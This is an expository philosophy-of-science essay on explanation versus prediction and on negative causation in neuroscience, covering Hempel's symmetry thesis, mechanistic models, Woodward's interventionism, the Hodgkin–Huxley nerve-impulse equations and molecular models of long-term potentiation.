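# Explanation, prediction and negative causation in neuroscience and in the study of neural networks

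## What explaining, predicting and negative causation mean

In the philosophy of science, to predict a phenomenon is to say in advance that it will occur, and to explain it is to show why or how it occurs. The barometer is the usual example of prediction without explanation. A storm tends to follow a sharp drop in a barometer's reading, so anyone with a barometer can forecast storms. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop and the storm. The drop itself does not cause the storm, which would come even if somebody smashed every barometer, as the philosophers Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*.

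The distinction between explaining and predicting matters in practice in neuroscience and in research on artificial neural networks, because people in both fields can often build a model that reproduces what a system does long before they know how the system does it. Many philosophers who study these sciences think that a model explains how a system works only if it describes the mechanism behind the behaviour. Negative causation, in which the cause, the effect or a step between them is an absence, poses a difficulty for this view. Descriptions of brains and networks often include blocked channels, silent cells and missing chemicals, and it is not obvious how something that isn't there can belong to a mechanism.

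### Hempel's symmetry thesis

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation was dominant in the mid-twentieth century, gave explanation and prediction the same logical form. On his covering-law model, an explanation is an argument whose premises state one or more general laws and the particular conditions that held beforehand, and whose conclusion describes the phenomenon. For example, heat makes copper expand, and somebody heated this copper rod, so it got longer. Anyone who knew the premises in time could have used the same argument to predict that the rod would get longer. An adequate explanation is therefore a potential prediction, and vice versa. They differ only in whether people already knew of the phenomenon when they produced the argument. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, summarizes the idea with the slogan that explanation is expectation.

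The barometer also fits this form. If it is a law that a storm follows a sharp drop in the reading, and the reading dropped sharply this afternoon, then the storm follows from the premises just as the longer rod did, yet the drop does not explain the storm. Similarly, one can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that neither explains why the pole is that tall. In Craver's example, nerve cell C sends signals to cells A and B, which do not influence each other. The activity of B predicts the activity of A without explaining it. Researchers who use brain scanners that track blood oxygen infer neural activity from changes in the blood, although the neural activity explains those changes. A generalization can also include an irrelevant factor. Men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant,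 but the pills do not explain why.

Defenders of the covering-law model tried to exclude such cases by restricting what may count as a law. If every coin in a man's pocket happens to be a dime, that generalisation should not explain why a given coin is a dime, so they required laws to mention no particular person, place or time. This requirement excludes the coin case but not the barometer case. One could reply that the barometer regularity is not a genuine law, since it fails whenever the instrument breaks, and Craver allows a more charitable reading of Hempel, on which the necessity in the argument mirrors a necessity in nature. But anyone who accepts either reply concedes that good arguments differ from bad ones because of what depends on what in the world, not because of their logical form.

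According to Craver, Hempel himself soon gave up the symmetry thesis. A similar view survives in cognitive science among advocates of dynamical models, which use equations to describe how a system's state changes over time. Gervais writes that people often credit these models with explanatory power because the models predict future states, a view Kaplan and Craver labelled "predictivism".

### Mechanisms and the models that describe them

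Mechanists propose that an explanation explains by describing a mechanism, rather than by having a particular form of argument. *Mechanisms in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon, which is the behaviour that somebody wants to predict or explain. Earlier definitions also required a mechanism to work regularly or to serve a function. The minimal definition drops both conditions but keeps organisation, because what a mechanism does depends on how its parts are arranged. A clock would stop telling the time if its parts were swapped around, whereas a heap of sand has the same mass however its grains are arranged.

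"Responsible" can refer to the causal history of a phenomenon or to its inner workings. Siegel and Craver illustrate the difference with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of it, T its temperature and R a constant. If Anna points a hair dryer at a balloon and the balloon pops, the law helps to explain the popping, because it describes how heating affects the pressure and volume of the gas. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when they get hot, because it only restates that fact in symbols. Explaining the expansion requires mentioning molecules. Whether an equation explains therefore depends on the phenomenon in question, so one has to identify the phenomenon before judging the model.

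Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, written in 2006, set out how models can fall short of describing a mechanism. Furthest away is the phenomenal model, which reproduces the inputs and outputs of a system and contains nothing about what lies between them. Ptolemy's model of the heavens gives the positions of the planets by means of circles upon circles, and nobody now thinks that the circles move the planets. A contraption built from a construction toy can play unbeatable noughts and crosses, and its gears reveal nothing about how people play. (Craver's main example, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the nerve impulse, is more contentious.)

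A mechanism sketch describes some of a mechanism's parts and activities and leaves gaps where the others should be. Some gaps are visible, such as an empty box in a diagram or a question mark. Others are hidden by what Craver calls filler terms, words that name an activity without giving any idea of what it consists in. A model of memory as encoding, storage and retrieval may well be true, but until someone can describe how a brain encodes anything, "encode" means little more than "some process, we know not what". Craver also lists "inhibit" as a filler term. Saying that one component inhibits another states a result without explaining how the first component produces it.

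How-possibly models describe parts that could produce the phenomenon, without evidence that they do. A programmer might simulate part of the visual system in the programming language LISP without supposing that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that actually produce the phenomenon. Stress could have caused stomach ulcers, and doctors once believed it did, but the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes them. Craver calls the models between these two how-plausibly models. They fit what researchers already know about the parts but don't yet rule out rival models.

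Phenomenal models, sketches, how-possibly models and how-actually models form a rough order of increasing merit, but two different things improve along the way. Filling in a sketch adds detail, while getting from how-possibly to how-actually takes evidence that the detail is right. A sketch that is true as far as it goes can therefore be more accurate than a fully worked-out model, which may be wrong about every part it names. A how-actually model can contain some falsehoods. For example, a physiologist may treat a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder and still have the mechanism right.

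### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver proposed an explicit test for distinguishing explanatory models from phenomenal ones, which philosophers call the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement, or 3M. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), they argue that a model in systems or cognitive neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping from elements of the model to elements of the mechanism. According to the full wording, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), the variables in the model must correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among those variables, which may be mathematical, must correspond to causal relations among the components.

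The clause about dependencies is needed because an equation has no direction. The period T of a pendulum with a small swing depends on its length L and on the acceleration of gravity g:

T = 2π√(L/g)

One can rearrange this into L = gT²/4π² and calculate the length from the period. Both equations are true and equally good for prediction. But lengthening a pendulum slows it down, while slowing it down doesn't make it longer. Craver uses the pendulum to argue that mathematics alone doesn't determine which variables are causes and which are effects, so somebody has to add a correct causal interpretation.

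Mechanists and their critics disagree about how much Kaplan and Craver said a model must map. According to *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, an article by the philosopher Lauren Ross, Kaplan and Craver argue that a model becomes more explanatory as it includes more relevant detail. Siegel and Craver deny that the requirement has this consequence. They say a model has to reveal something about the mechanism, which does not imply that it must include every detail or that more detail is better. Their test case is a network model of how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue. The model explains retrieval if it captures how the real memory system is organised, no matter how many facts about neurons it leaves out. If it only matches cues to memories, and nothing inside it corresponds to anything in the brain, it is a phenomenal model.

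The weaker reading is easier to defend, and it answers the objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports from several philosophers, that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. But Ross describes significant resistance in dynamical neuroscience from people who think a mathematical model can explain without referring to the underlying mechanism at all. Changing the amount of detail required will not settle that dispute, because it is about whether all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic.

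### Interventions and what-if questions

The mapping requirement depends on the idea of a causal relation, for which Kaplan and Craver turn to the philosopher James Woodward. His account starts from intervention, a change to one variable that affects others only through that variable. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the needle, and it leaves the weather unchanged. A drop in air pressure moves the needle and changes the weather, but it is not an intervention on the needle, because the pressure affects the weather by another route. This distinction separates causes from mere signs. In the formulation of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Nobody needs to have carried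 out the intervention.

On Woodward's view, explaining a phenomenon means being able to answer what-if questions about how it would differ if some condition changed. For example, we can use the gas law to work out that heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin would raise its pressure by a tenth. An explanation is deeper when it lets us answer more of these questions.

Craver builds on this to argue that explanatory models are preferable to phenomenal ones because they support control under more conditions. He appeals to usefulness because a stubborn opponent can always insist that Ptolemy's circles explain the motion of the planets, however many other examples from the history of science are offered. A phenomenal model answers what-if questions only about the inputs it already covers. A description of the mechanism also shows why those inputs lead to those outputs,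 and therefore when the relation would change or break down. Someone who knows the parts can work out what will happen if one of them fails or is deliberately altered.

As indirect evidence, Craver cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. With a trap in the floor of the tube, three of the seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap on top and made it harmless. Craver takes this to show the disadvantage of knowing regularities without knowing the mechanism. The example is weaker than he presents it. The animals' behavior suggests that they had not understood what the trap did, but it still got the peanut out, so their lack of understanding did them no harm on this test.

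A more serious worry is that people could answer what-if questions with a model that describes no mechanism. A complete table of a system's outputs for every input, including the inputs that arise when parts break, would let them answer every such question in its range. Craver accepts in his 2014 paper that one can always contrive such a model once the complete behaviour is known. He replies that hardly anybody is ever in that position, and that researchers are far more likely to predict correctly in new conditions if they know something about the mechanism. This seems correct, but it makes the advantage of knowing the mechanism a practical one, and its size will depend on how easily people can test a system across the conditions they care about.

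### Production, difference-making and absences

Under Woodward's interventionist test, X is a cause of Y, or a difference-maker for it, when changing X by intervention would change Y. An older and perhaps more intuitive idea is production, in which a cause brings about its effect through a connected physical process or activity. Wesley Salmon, who did much to revive causal accounts of explanation in the 1980s, held this view. In his later work, causal processes carry conserved quantities such as energy and momentum through space and time, and exchange them where they meet. Other mechanists, among them Peter Machamer and James Bogen, emphasise particular activities such as pushing and attracting. According to Siegel and Craver, these mechanists object that interventionism reduces causation to inputs and outputs and leaves out how one becomes the other.

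When one billiard ball knocks another into a pocket, the two ideas agree. The first ball hands over momentum, and without the collision the second would have stayed put. They come apart over absences, for which philosophers have a small vocabulary:

- An omission is something that does not happen and whose not happening people cite as a cause. Nobody waters a house plant, and it dies.
- Prevention is causation whose effect is that something does not happen. A goalkeeper catches the ball, and there is no goal.
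- Double prevention means preventing something that would itself have prevented the effect. Someone pulls the plug out of a bath and the water runs away. The plug had been keeping the water in, and the hand puts a stop to that.

Absences are a problem for the view that causes must be physically connected to their effects. If a plant dies because nobody watered it, the missing watering has no energy or momentum to pass on, and no physical process connects it to the plant's death. Draining a bath does start with a real event, pulling the plug, but gravity drives the water down the drain, not the pull.

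The *Mechanisms in Science* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists omission and double prevention among the known difficulties for accounts based on conserved quantities. Difference-making accounts can handle both, because the plant would have lived if it had been watered, and the bath would have stayed full if the plug had been left in. But they count too many things as causes. The plant would also have lived if the neighbours had watered it, so their failure to do so counts as a cause of its death. A defender of production can answer that an absence is never really a cause, and that talk of omissions is shorthand for what the real processes did in the meantime, such as the plant's cells drying out. It is less clear whether this answer works for double prevention, because many ordinary devices and some parts of the brain work by releasing something that was held back.

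### Basic terms for brains and networks

A neuron is a cell that sends signals by changing the voltage across its outer membrane, called the membrane potential. At rest, positive ions line the outside of the membrane and negative ions the inside, which gives a typical cell a potential of −60 to −70 millivolts, according to Craver. If the potential rises past a threshold, sodium and potassium ions rush across the membrane and the neuron fires an action potential, or nerve impulse, in which the voltage rises rapidly to roughly +35 millivolts and falls back. Neurons communicate at junctions called synapses. At most of them, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell and so alters the flow of ions there. Excitation makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, and inhibition makes it less likely. Disinhibition is double prevention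 between neurons, in which one neuron inhibits a second and so stops it from inhibiting a third.

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, usually run as a computer program, that consists of many simple units in successive layers. Each unit has an activation, which is a number. To compute it, the program multiplies each activation the unit receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function f to the total. In symbols, a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's the weights and b the bias. One common f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the last layer gives outputs close to the desired ones. A positive weight acts something like excitation and a negative weight something like inhibition. Early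 enthusiasts for such networks emphasized their likeness to the brain, but, as Craver notes, later debate showed how much the models differ from real neurons.

Three units are enough to build a double prevention. Let A be 0 or 1, let B = max(0, 1 − A) and let C = max(0, 1 − B). When A is 0, B is 1 and C is 0. Changing A to 1 lowers B to 0 and raises C to 1, so A is a cause of C by Woodward's test. But B now contributes nothing to C, and C's activation comes entirely from its own bias.

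## The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse

Much of the philosophical dispute about prediction and explanation in neuroscience concerns one set of equations. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) used them in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* to calculate the shape, size and speed of a nerve impulse. The two Cambridge physiologists won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1963. The equations predict the impulse well, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to infer too much from that, and philosophers disagree about what the warning meant.

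### The squid axon and the voltage clamp

An axon is the long fibre that carries a neuron's impulses. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked on the giant axon of the squid *Loligo*, which can be half a millimetre thick, so they could run a long electrode down its inside. When they started, most physiologists accepted a theory that Julius Bernstein had published in 1902. *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (Brown, 2022) reports that Bernstein thought the resting membrane lets through potassium but not other ions, and loses this selectivity during an impulse. The voltage across the membrane should then rise to about zero and stop. But in 1939 Hodgkin and Huxley found that the inside of the fibre briefly becomes positive (Huxley, 2002, *From overshoot to voltage clamp*).

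It is hard to find the cause by watching an axon fire, because the process is a loop. The voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the movement of ions is an electric current that changes the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley broke the loop with a voltage clamp, which they first used in 1948. The clamp is an electronic circuit that supplies whatever current is needed to hold the voltage at a value the experimenter chooses. Once the voltage is steady, the experimenter can work out how much current the ions are carrying from how much the circuit supplies. In Woodward's terms, the clamp is an intervention on the voltage.

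To find out which ions carried the current, Hodgkin and Huxley compared axons in ordinary seawater with axons in seawater whose sodium they had replaced with choline. When they lowered the sodium outside the axon far enough, the sodium current flowed outwards instead of inwards at the same voltage, but it still rose and fell over the same time course. They concluded that the voltage, not the current, controls how easily sodium crosses the membrane.

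### The 1952 equations

The main equation gives the total current I through a square centimetre of membrane:

I = C·dV/dt + GK·n⁴·(V − VK) + GNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + GL·(V − VL)

V is the voltage, measured from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does, and C is its capacitance. The other three terms are the potassium current, the sodium current, and a small "leak" current carried by chloride and other ions. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions cross) multiplied by a driving force. VK is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move in or out, so V − VK is the driving force on potassium, and similarly for the others. GK and GNa are the membrane's maximum conductances for potassium and sodium, and n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of them in use at a given moment. The leak conductance GL is constant.

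The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1, and each follows an equation of the same form. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, n settles at α/(α + β). Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical picture to go with this. Perhaps potassium can cross only where four particles in the membrane are all in the right position. If n is the chance that any one of them is in position, n⁴ is the chance that all four are. Sodium would need three activating particles in position and no fourth particle blocking the way, so h is the chance that nothing is blocking the site.

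The conductances at rest can be calculated from the constants in the paper. For n, the rates per millisecond are α = 0.01(V + 10)/(e^((V + 10)/10) − 1) and β = 0.125e^(V/80). The paper counts V as negative when the inside becomes more positive, the opposite of the modern convention. At rest V is zero, so α = 0.058, β = 0.125 and n = α/(α + β) = 0.318, which makes n⁴ about 0.0102. With GK at 36 millimhos per square centimetre, the potassium conductance at rest is about 0.37. The same procedure gives m = 0.053 and h = 0.596, so m³h is about 0.000088. With GNa at 120, the sodium conductance is only 0.011. A resting axon therefore conducts potassium about 35 times as well as sodium, although its maximum conductance for sodium is more than three times its maximum for potassium.

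The steady values of the three variables at other voltages, from the same formulas, are:

| Variable | At rest | 100 millivolts above rest | 30 millivolts below rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| m | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| h | 0.60 | 0.0005 | 0.99 |

At 100 millivolts above rest, m approaches its new value with a time constant of about 0.13 milliseconds, while the time constants of n and h are about 1 millisecond. The rise in m therefore lets sodium cross before the fall in h stops it. If the three variables changed equally fast, sodium could hardly cross at all, because h is almost zero at high voltages. The sodium rushing in raises the voltage, which raises m further. Then h falls, n rises, and potassium flows out and brings the voltage back down.

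### What the model predicted

Hodgkin and Huxley derived the equations and constants entirely from voltage-clamp records, then applied them without adjustment to axons that were free to fire. The calculated impulse has about the right height, form and duration at two temperatures. This agreement is more impressive than a good fit to the original data would have been. The model also predicts a threshold below which a shock produces no impulse, and a refractory period after each impulse during which the axon does not respond fully to another shock.

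To calculate the speed of an impulse, Hodgkin and Huxley had to start with a guess, because the equation for a travelling impulse contains the speed. They then solved the equation in small steps. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage grew towards plus or minus infinity, so they adjusted the guess and began again, until the voltage returned to its resting value. For a fibre whose thickness and electrical properties they had measured, they calculated a speed of 18.8 metres per second, about 11% below the measured speed of 21.2 metres per second. They left some of the calculated impulses unfinished because the arithmetic was so laborious.

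The refractory period is a phenomenon in which something does not happen. A shock that would normally make the axon fire has little effect, because h is still low and n still high from the previous impulse. A more surprising phenomenon is anode break excitation, in which an axon fires when the experimenter stops a current that was holding its voltage below rest. The absence of the current seems to cause the impulse. According to Hodgkin and Huxley, the current had lowered the potassium conductance and removed the block on sodium, and these effects outlast it. As the table shows, a long hold at 30 millivolts below rest raises h from 0.60 to 0.99 and lowers n from 0.32 to 0.04. When the voltage returns to rest, more sodium than usual comes in and less potassium goes out, so the voltage keeps rising. This is partly a case of double prevention, since the current removes something that would have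 kept sodium out. The model needs no special treatment of absences, because it represents the removal of the block as an increase in h.

The calculated peaks were too sharp because the potassium conductance in the model rose too early. The model also overestimated how much potassium is exchanged across the membrane during an impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this overestimate.

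### Craver's verdict

Near the end of the paper, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they tentatively had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the axon's behaviour equally well. Craver accepts this, and thinks the equations summarise the experimental results and predict new ones but do not explain the impulse. He compares them to Ptolemy's circles.

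His main reason is that Hodgkin and Huxley chose the variables n, m and h to fit the curves from the voltage clamp, and where several choices would fit, they took the convenient one. For example, they could have described sodium with one variable and a more complicated equation, but two variables with simple equations were easier to apply. A different choice might have suggested different particles, or none. So the particles are at most a how-possibly model, which Hodgkin and Huxley had no reason to prefer to its rivals.

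Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who pointed out that lookup tables could have replaced the equations for the conductances. A table with the right numbers would give the same impulse, but it clearly wouldn't describe what the membrane does. Hodgkin and Huxley did something close to this when, to save time, they calculated the impulse from tables that listed each α and β at intervals of one millivolt.

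I think Mauk's point is right, but it applies to only part of the model.

If tables replaced n, m and h, the main equation would still contain separate currents for potassium and sodium, their driving forces and the charge on the membrane. These terms correspond to real ions and currents. Craver accepts much of this. He applies the label "phenomenological" specifically to the equations for n, m and h, and he allows that the whole set explains a good deal when combined with a circuit diagram and an account of how membranes work. As with the gas law and the balloon, whether the model explains depends on the phenomenon. It helps to explain why the voltage rises and falls, given how the conductances change, but not why the conductances change as they do.

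Craver's point about the pendulum applies here too. The main equation can be rearranged to calculate a conductance from the voltage and the current, and it does not show which dependencies are causal. But Hodgkin and Huxley had experimental grounds for reading the dependence of conductance on voltage as causal, because they had set the voltage themselves with the clamp and observed the conductances change in response. The philosopher Pence, in *Potential Controversies* (2017), likewise defends the model as causal and argues that Craver's interpretation rests on a problematic reading of the 1952 work.

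How one reads Hodgkin and Huxley's warning matters because *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (Craver 2008) uses it against the covering-law account. Features of the impulse can be derived from the laws of physics and chemistry in the model, so it looks like an ideal covering-law explanation. If Hodgkin and Huxley were right that it explains nothing, deriving a phenomenon from laws is not enough to explain it. But directly after the warning they wrote that simple changes in permeability, in response to voltage, are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had fitted. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, by Levy, credits Marcel Weber as the first in this debate to point that out. The two statements are compatible, because Hodgkin and Huxley claimed to have explained the impulse by changes in permeability but denied having evidence about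 what causes those changes.

### The discovery of ion channels

In the 1960s Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to fill this gap. They proposed that ions cross the membrane through water-filled pores in proteins, that sodium and potassium have different pores, and that gates open and close them. Many of their colleagues thought this premature, and "channel" was at that stage a filler term. In a passage Craver quotes, Hille recalls that at meetings between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

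Biochemists later isolated the channel proteins and worked out their composition. As Levy describes it, the potassium channel has four subunits, which change shape as it opens. The pore twists open when the voltage changes. Nothing travels from the outside of the membrane to the inside, although Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined particles doing so. Once a channel is open, a ball-shaped piece of protein can swing into its mouth and plug it.

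Knowledge of the channels lets people answer what-if questions that the 1952 equations leave open. Tetrodotoxin, for example, prevents impulses by blocking sodium channels. Someone with only the equations could set GNa to zero and calculate that the axon would not fire, but could not work out that a molecule might cause this by plugging a pore. Similarly, a low h in the equations means only that little sodium can cross. The discovery that a ball blocks the mouth of the pore shows how one thing can keep another from happening. Craver says the word "inhibit" by itself leaves this unexplained.

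Craver holds that these discoveries turned a model of the impulse into an explanation of it. That seems too strong if it means that no part of the impulse had been explained before. Physiologists already knew that sodium flows in and potassium flows out, and in what order. They had a mechanism sketch with a clearly marked gap at the step where voltage alters conductance.

### Levy's defence of the model

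Levy objects even to calling the model a sketch. The gaps in a sketch come from ignorance, whereas an abstraction leaves out detail because it is not needed. Levy thinks Hodgkin and Huxley produced an abstraction, which explains how the electrical behaviour of a whole axon arises from a very large number of small events.

He agrees that the model doesn't explain how a single molecule changes from letting ions through to keeping them out, but he separates this from the question of how the states of many such molecules add up to an impulse. To answer the second question, he says, it is enough to assume that the membrane contains many separate gates, that each is either open or closed, and that the chance of each being open depends on the voltage and not on the other gates. Each gate opens and closes at random, but over thousands of gates the randomness averages out, so the total conductance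 changes smoothly, as the equations require. On this reading, n⁴ and m³h are the proportions of potassium and sodium gates that are open.

Levy supports his reading with later experiments. From the late 1970s, patch clamping allowed researchers to record the current through a single channel. In 1980 Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells, in which the current jumps between levels in random steps. When they added up several hundred recordings, the total resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. They did this without knowing the channel's structure, so Levy concludes that structural research was not what the 1952 model was missing.

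It is less certain how far Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture. Levy concedes that they never set it out explicitly, but he argues that they had evidence for it, partly because they had ruled out the main alternative, in which a carrier molecule picks up a sodium ion and takes it across. Their paper is more cautious than he suggests. One detailed version of the carrier theory predicted a large outward current before the inward one, and they found no such current, but they added that sodium might still cross with the help of some other carrier. The equations would also fit a membrane with pores that widened gradually, and only later did recordings from single channels show that real ones open and close in steps. Levy's explanation therefore depends on an interpretation of the equations that other people confirmed nearly thirty years later. This supports Craver's view that equations need a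 physical interpretation before they explain, though the interpretation can be much less detailed than he asks for.

In Levy's brief description, Weber first used the model to defend a version of the covering-law account. He later moved closer to the view that explanations cite causes, but continued to stress the role of physical laws. The model uses Ohm's law to calculate a current from a conductance and a driving force. But the law applies equally well to a copper wire, so it can't explain what is peculiar to an axon, which is that its conductance depends on the voltage.

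### How much detail an explanation needs

Levy is one of several critics, including Batterman and Rice, Chirimuuta and Ross, who think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation or at least do it no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Michael Strevens that suggests why. Suppose a rock breaks a window. A full physical description would include everything that influenced the size and path of each splinter. If the question is only why the window broke, most of this makes no difference, and Strevens would remove any detail if the rest still implies that the window broke.

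A further advantage of the Hodgkin–Huxley model is that other researchers have been able to adapt it to neurons with different channels. This seems to be possible because the model lacks detail; an atom-by-atom description of the squid's channels would be hard to reuse. In 1971 Connor and Stevens modelled neurons from gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs, by adding a second potassium current to an equation of the same form. The extra current makes the impulses shorter and lets the neuron's firing rate increase smoothly from its threshold instead of jumping.

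The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* report Craver's reply that an ideally complete description would often be too unwieldy to use, and that scientists have good practical reasons to leave details out. On this defence, scientists omit details only because of human limits, whereas the critics think a shorter explanation can be better in itself.

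Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer in 2020. They argue that only relevant details count towards an explanation's completeness, and that relevance depends on the alternative with which the phenomenon is contrasted. An explanation of why an axon fired rather than staying at rest has to mention the shock, the threshold and the inflow of sodium, but not the composition of the channel protein. An explanation of why the sodium current stops while the voltage is still high, rather than continuing as the potassium current does, would be incomplete if it left out whatever plugs the channel.

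This removes much of the disagreement. By Craver and Kaplan's standard, the 1952 model could be close to complete for some contrasts and badly incomplete for others, which is close to what Levy says about his two questions. But it is still unclear where relevance stops. The shape of a channel makes a difference to the current, the arrangement of its atoms makes a difference to its shape, and so on. If everything that makes a difference to a relevant part is itself relevant, a complete explanation must again include the unwanted detail. Mechanists could reply that many different arrangements of atoms would have given the same current, so the exact arrangement makes no difference to the contrast in question. But that reply gives the critics most of what they wanted, because a correct explanation of the current can then ignore the atoms altogether.

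### Was the match with the channels luck?

Hodgkin and Huxley raised n to the fourth power, and the potassium channel turned out to have four subunits. In a footnote, Craver calls such correspondences imperfect and "merely fortuitous". They might instead be a sign that the equations described something about the membrane before anyone could observe it.

Hodgkin and Huxley used a power of n because the potassium conductance rises differently from how it falls. When the experimenter raises the voltage, the conductance hardly changes at first and then climbs. When the voltage drops back, the conductance starts to fall immediately. A fourth power reproduces both. If t is the time since the change and τ the time constant of n, a rise from zero follows (1 − e^(−t/τ))⁴ and a fall to zero follows e^(−4t/τ). After a tenth of the time constant, the rising conductance has reached less than a ten-thousandth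 of its final value, while the falling one has lost about a third of its initial value. This is what we should expect if several things have to be in place before ions can cross, and the loss of any one of them stops the flow.

The data did not require an exponent of four. Hodgkin and Huxley said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, since the real conductance is even slower to start rising, but that the improvement was not worth the extra complication. With a modern computer they might well have chosen six, and there would have been no match. The curves were also not evidence of separate particles, because a single molecule that had to pass through several stages before it opened could also produce a delay.

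Hodgkin and Huxley were more confident in inferring that the sodium conductance depends on the movement of some part of the membrane with a large effective charge, a conclusion they thought difficult to avoid. The conductance increases about 2.7-fold for every 4 millivolts by which the voltage rises. At room temperature, a particle with a single elementary charge would need a rise of about 25 millivolts to produce the same increase, so the moving part must behave as though it had about six charges. They based this claim about the mechanism on the steepness of the measured curves, not on the success of the finished model.

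Craver is therefore probably right that the agreement on the number four was largely luck. But the equations suit a channel that opens in several voltage-controlled steps because Hodgkin and Huxley had built them to reproduce the delay and steepness that such a channel causes.

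## Models of early long-term potentiation

Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after a short burst of activity. A synapse is stronger when the same signal from the sending neuron produces a larger change of voltage in the receiving one. Many neuroscientists believe that brains form memories partly through LTP. Some models of LTP are rules that modellers fitted to recordings, much as Hodgkin and Huxley fitted n, m and h. These rules predict how much a synapse will change without describing any molecules, while other models do describe them. The best-known molecular model correctly predicted that a small mutation would abolish LTP, but later experiments suggest that its explanation for this effect was wrong.

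### Discovery and phases

Terje Lømo first reported the effect in 1966, and he and Tim Bliss published a full study in 1973. They stimulated fibres in anaesthetised rabbits that lead into the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. As Sullivan recounts in *Long-term potentiation* (2016), they tested the synapses with single shocks, delivered rapid trains of pulses (for example, 100 a second for 3 or 4 seconds), and then tested them with single shocks again. The synapses' response grew in 43% of the experiments. Bliss and Lømo also measured how strongly and how soon the receiving cells fired, and all three measures changed together in only 29%. They concluded that two independent mechanisms were at work, one in the synapses and one that made the receiving cells more excitable.

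Craver (2003) interviewed Bliss and Lømo for *The Making of a Memory Mechanism* and found that the early researchers studied the hippocampus because it was a convenient preparation and because of its role in epilepsy. The link with memory was a separate idea, though histories of the subject often describe Bliss and Lømo as trying to find out how brains store memories.

Researchers usually divide LTP into an early phase that needs no new protein and a late phase that does. According to a textbook page from Oxford University Press, the early phase lasts a few hours at most, and some studies use four bursts of stimulation to produce the late phase and one to produce the early phase. Nicoll and Schulman (2023), in *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*, put the usual boundary at one hour but doubt that it marks a real division. They cite two carefully controlled studies in which blocking protein synthesis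 had no effect even on late LTP. Most work on the mechanisms of LTP concerns the first hour.

### From calcium to AMPA receptors

These synapses use the neurotransmitter glutamate, which binds to two types of receptor on the receiving cell. AMPA receptors carry most of the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors let calcium in, but only if glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already depolarised (its voltage is above the resting value). Calcium then binds to the protein calmodulin, and together they activate CaMKII. This enzyme is a kinase, so it attaches phosphate groups to proteins, which changes how they behave.

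CaMKII has twelve subunits arranged in two rings. At rest, an autoinhibitory segment of each subunit blocks its catalytic site and keeps the subunit inactive. Calcium and calmodulin pull this segment away. A neighbouring subunit can then attach a phosphate to the exposed segment at T286, which prevents the segment from blocking the site again. The subunit therefore stays active after the calcium has gone.

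The activation of CaMKII is a case of double prevention, since calcium and calmodulin remove a block that prevents the enzyme from working. The phosphate at T286 then prevents the block from returning. "Inhibit" is not a filler term here, because biochemists can describe the segment that blocks the enzyme, the groove it covers and the change of shape that uncovers the groove.

The active enzyme moves to the synapse and binds to GluN2B, one of the proteins that make up the NMDA receptor. More AMPA receptors then collect at the synapse, so the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect. Nicoll and Schulman suggest that CaMKII and GluN2B rearrange the proteins beneath the synapse, possibly by forming droplets that separate from the surrounding fluid. They acknowledge that the evidence is firmer for some steps than for others. Bliss and Collingridge's *Expression of NMDA receptor-dependent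 LTP in the hippocampus* (2013) argues that the sending cell changes as well as the receiving cell, but Nicoll and Schulman think the evidence that the change is mainly in the receiving cell is overwhelming.

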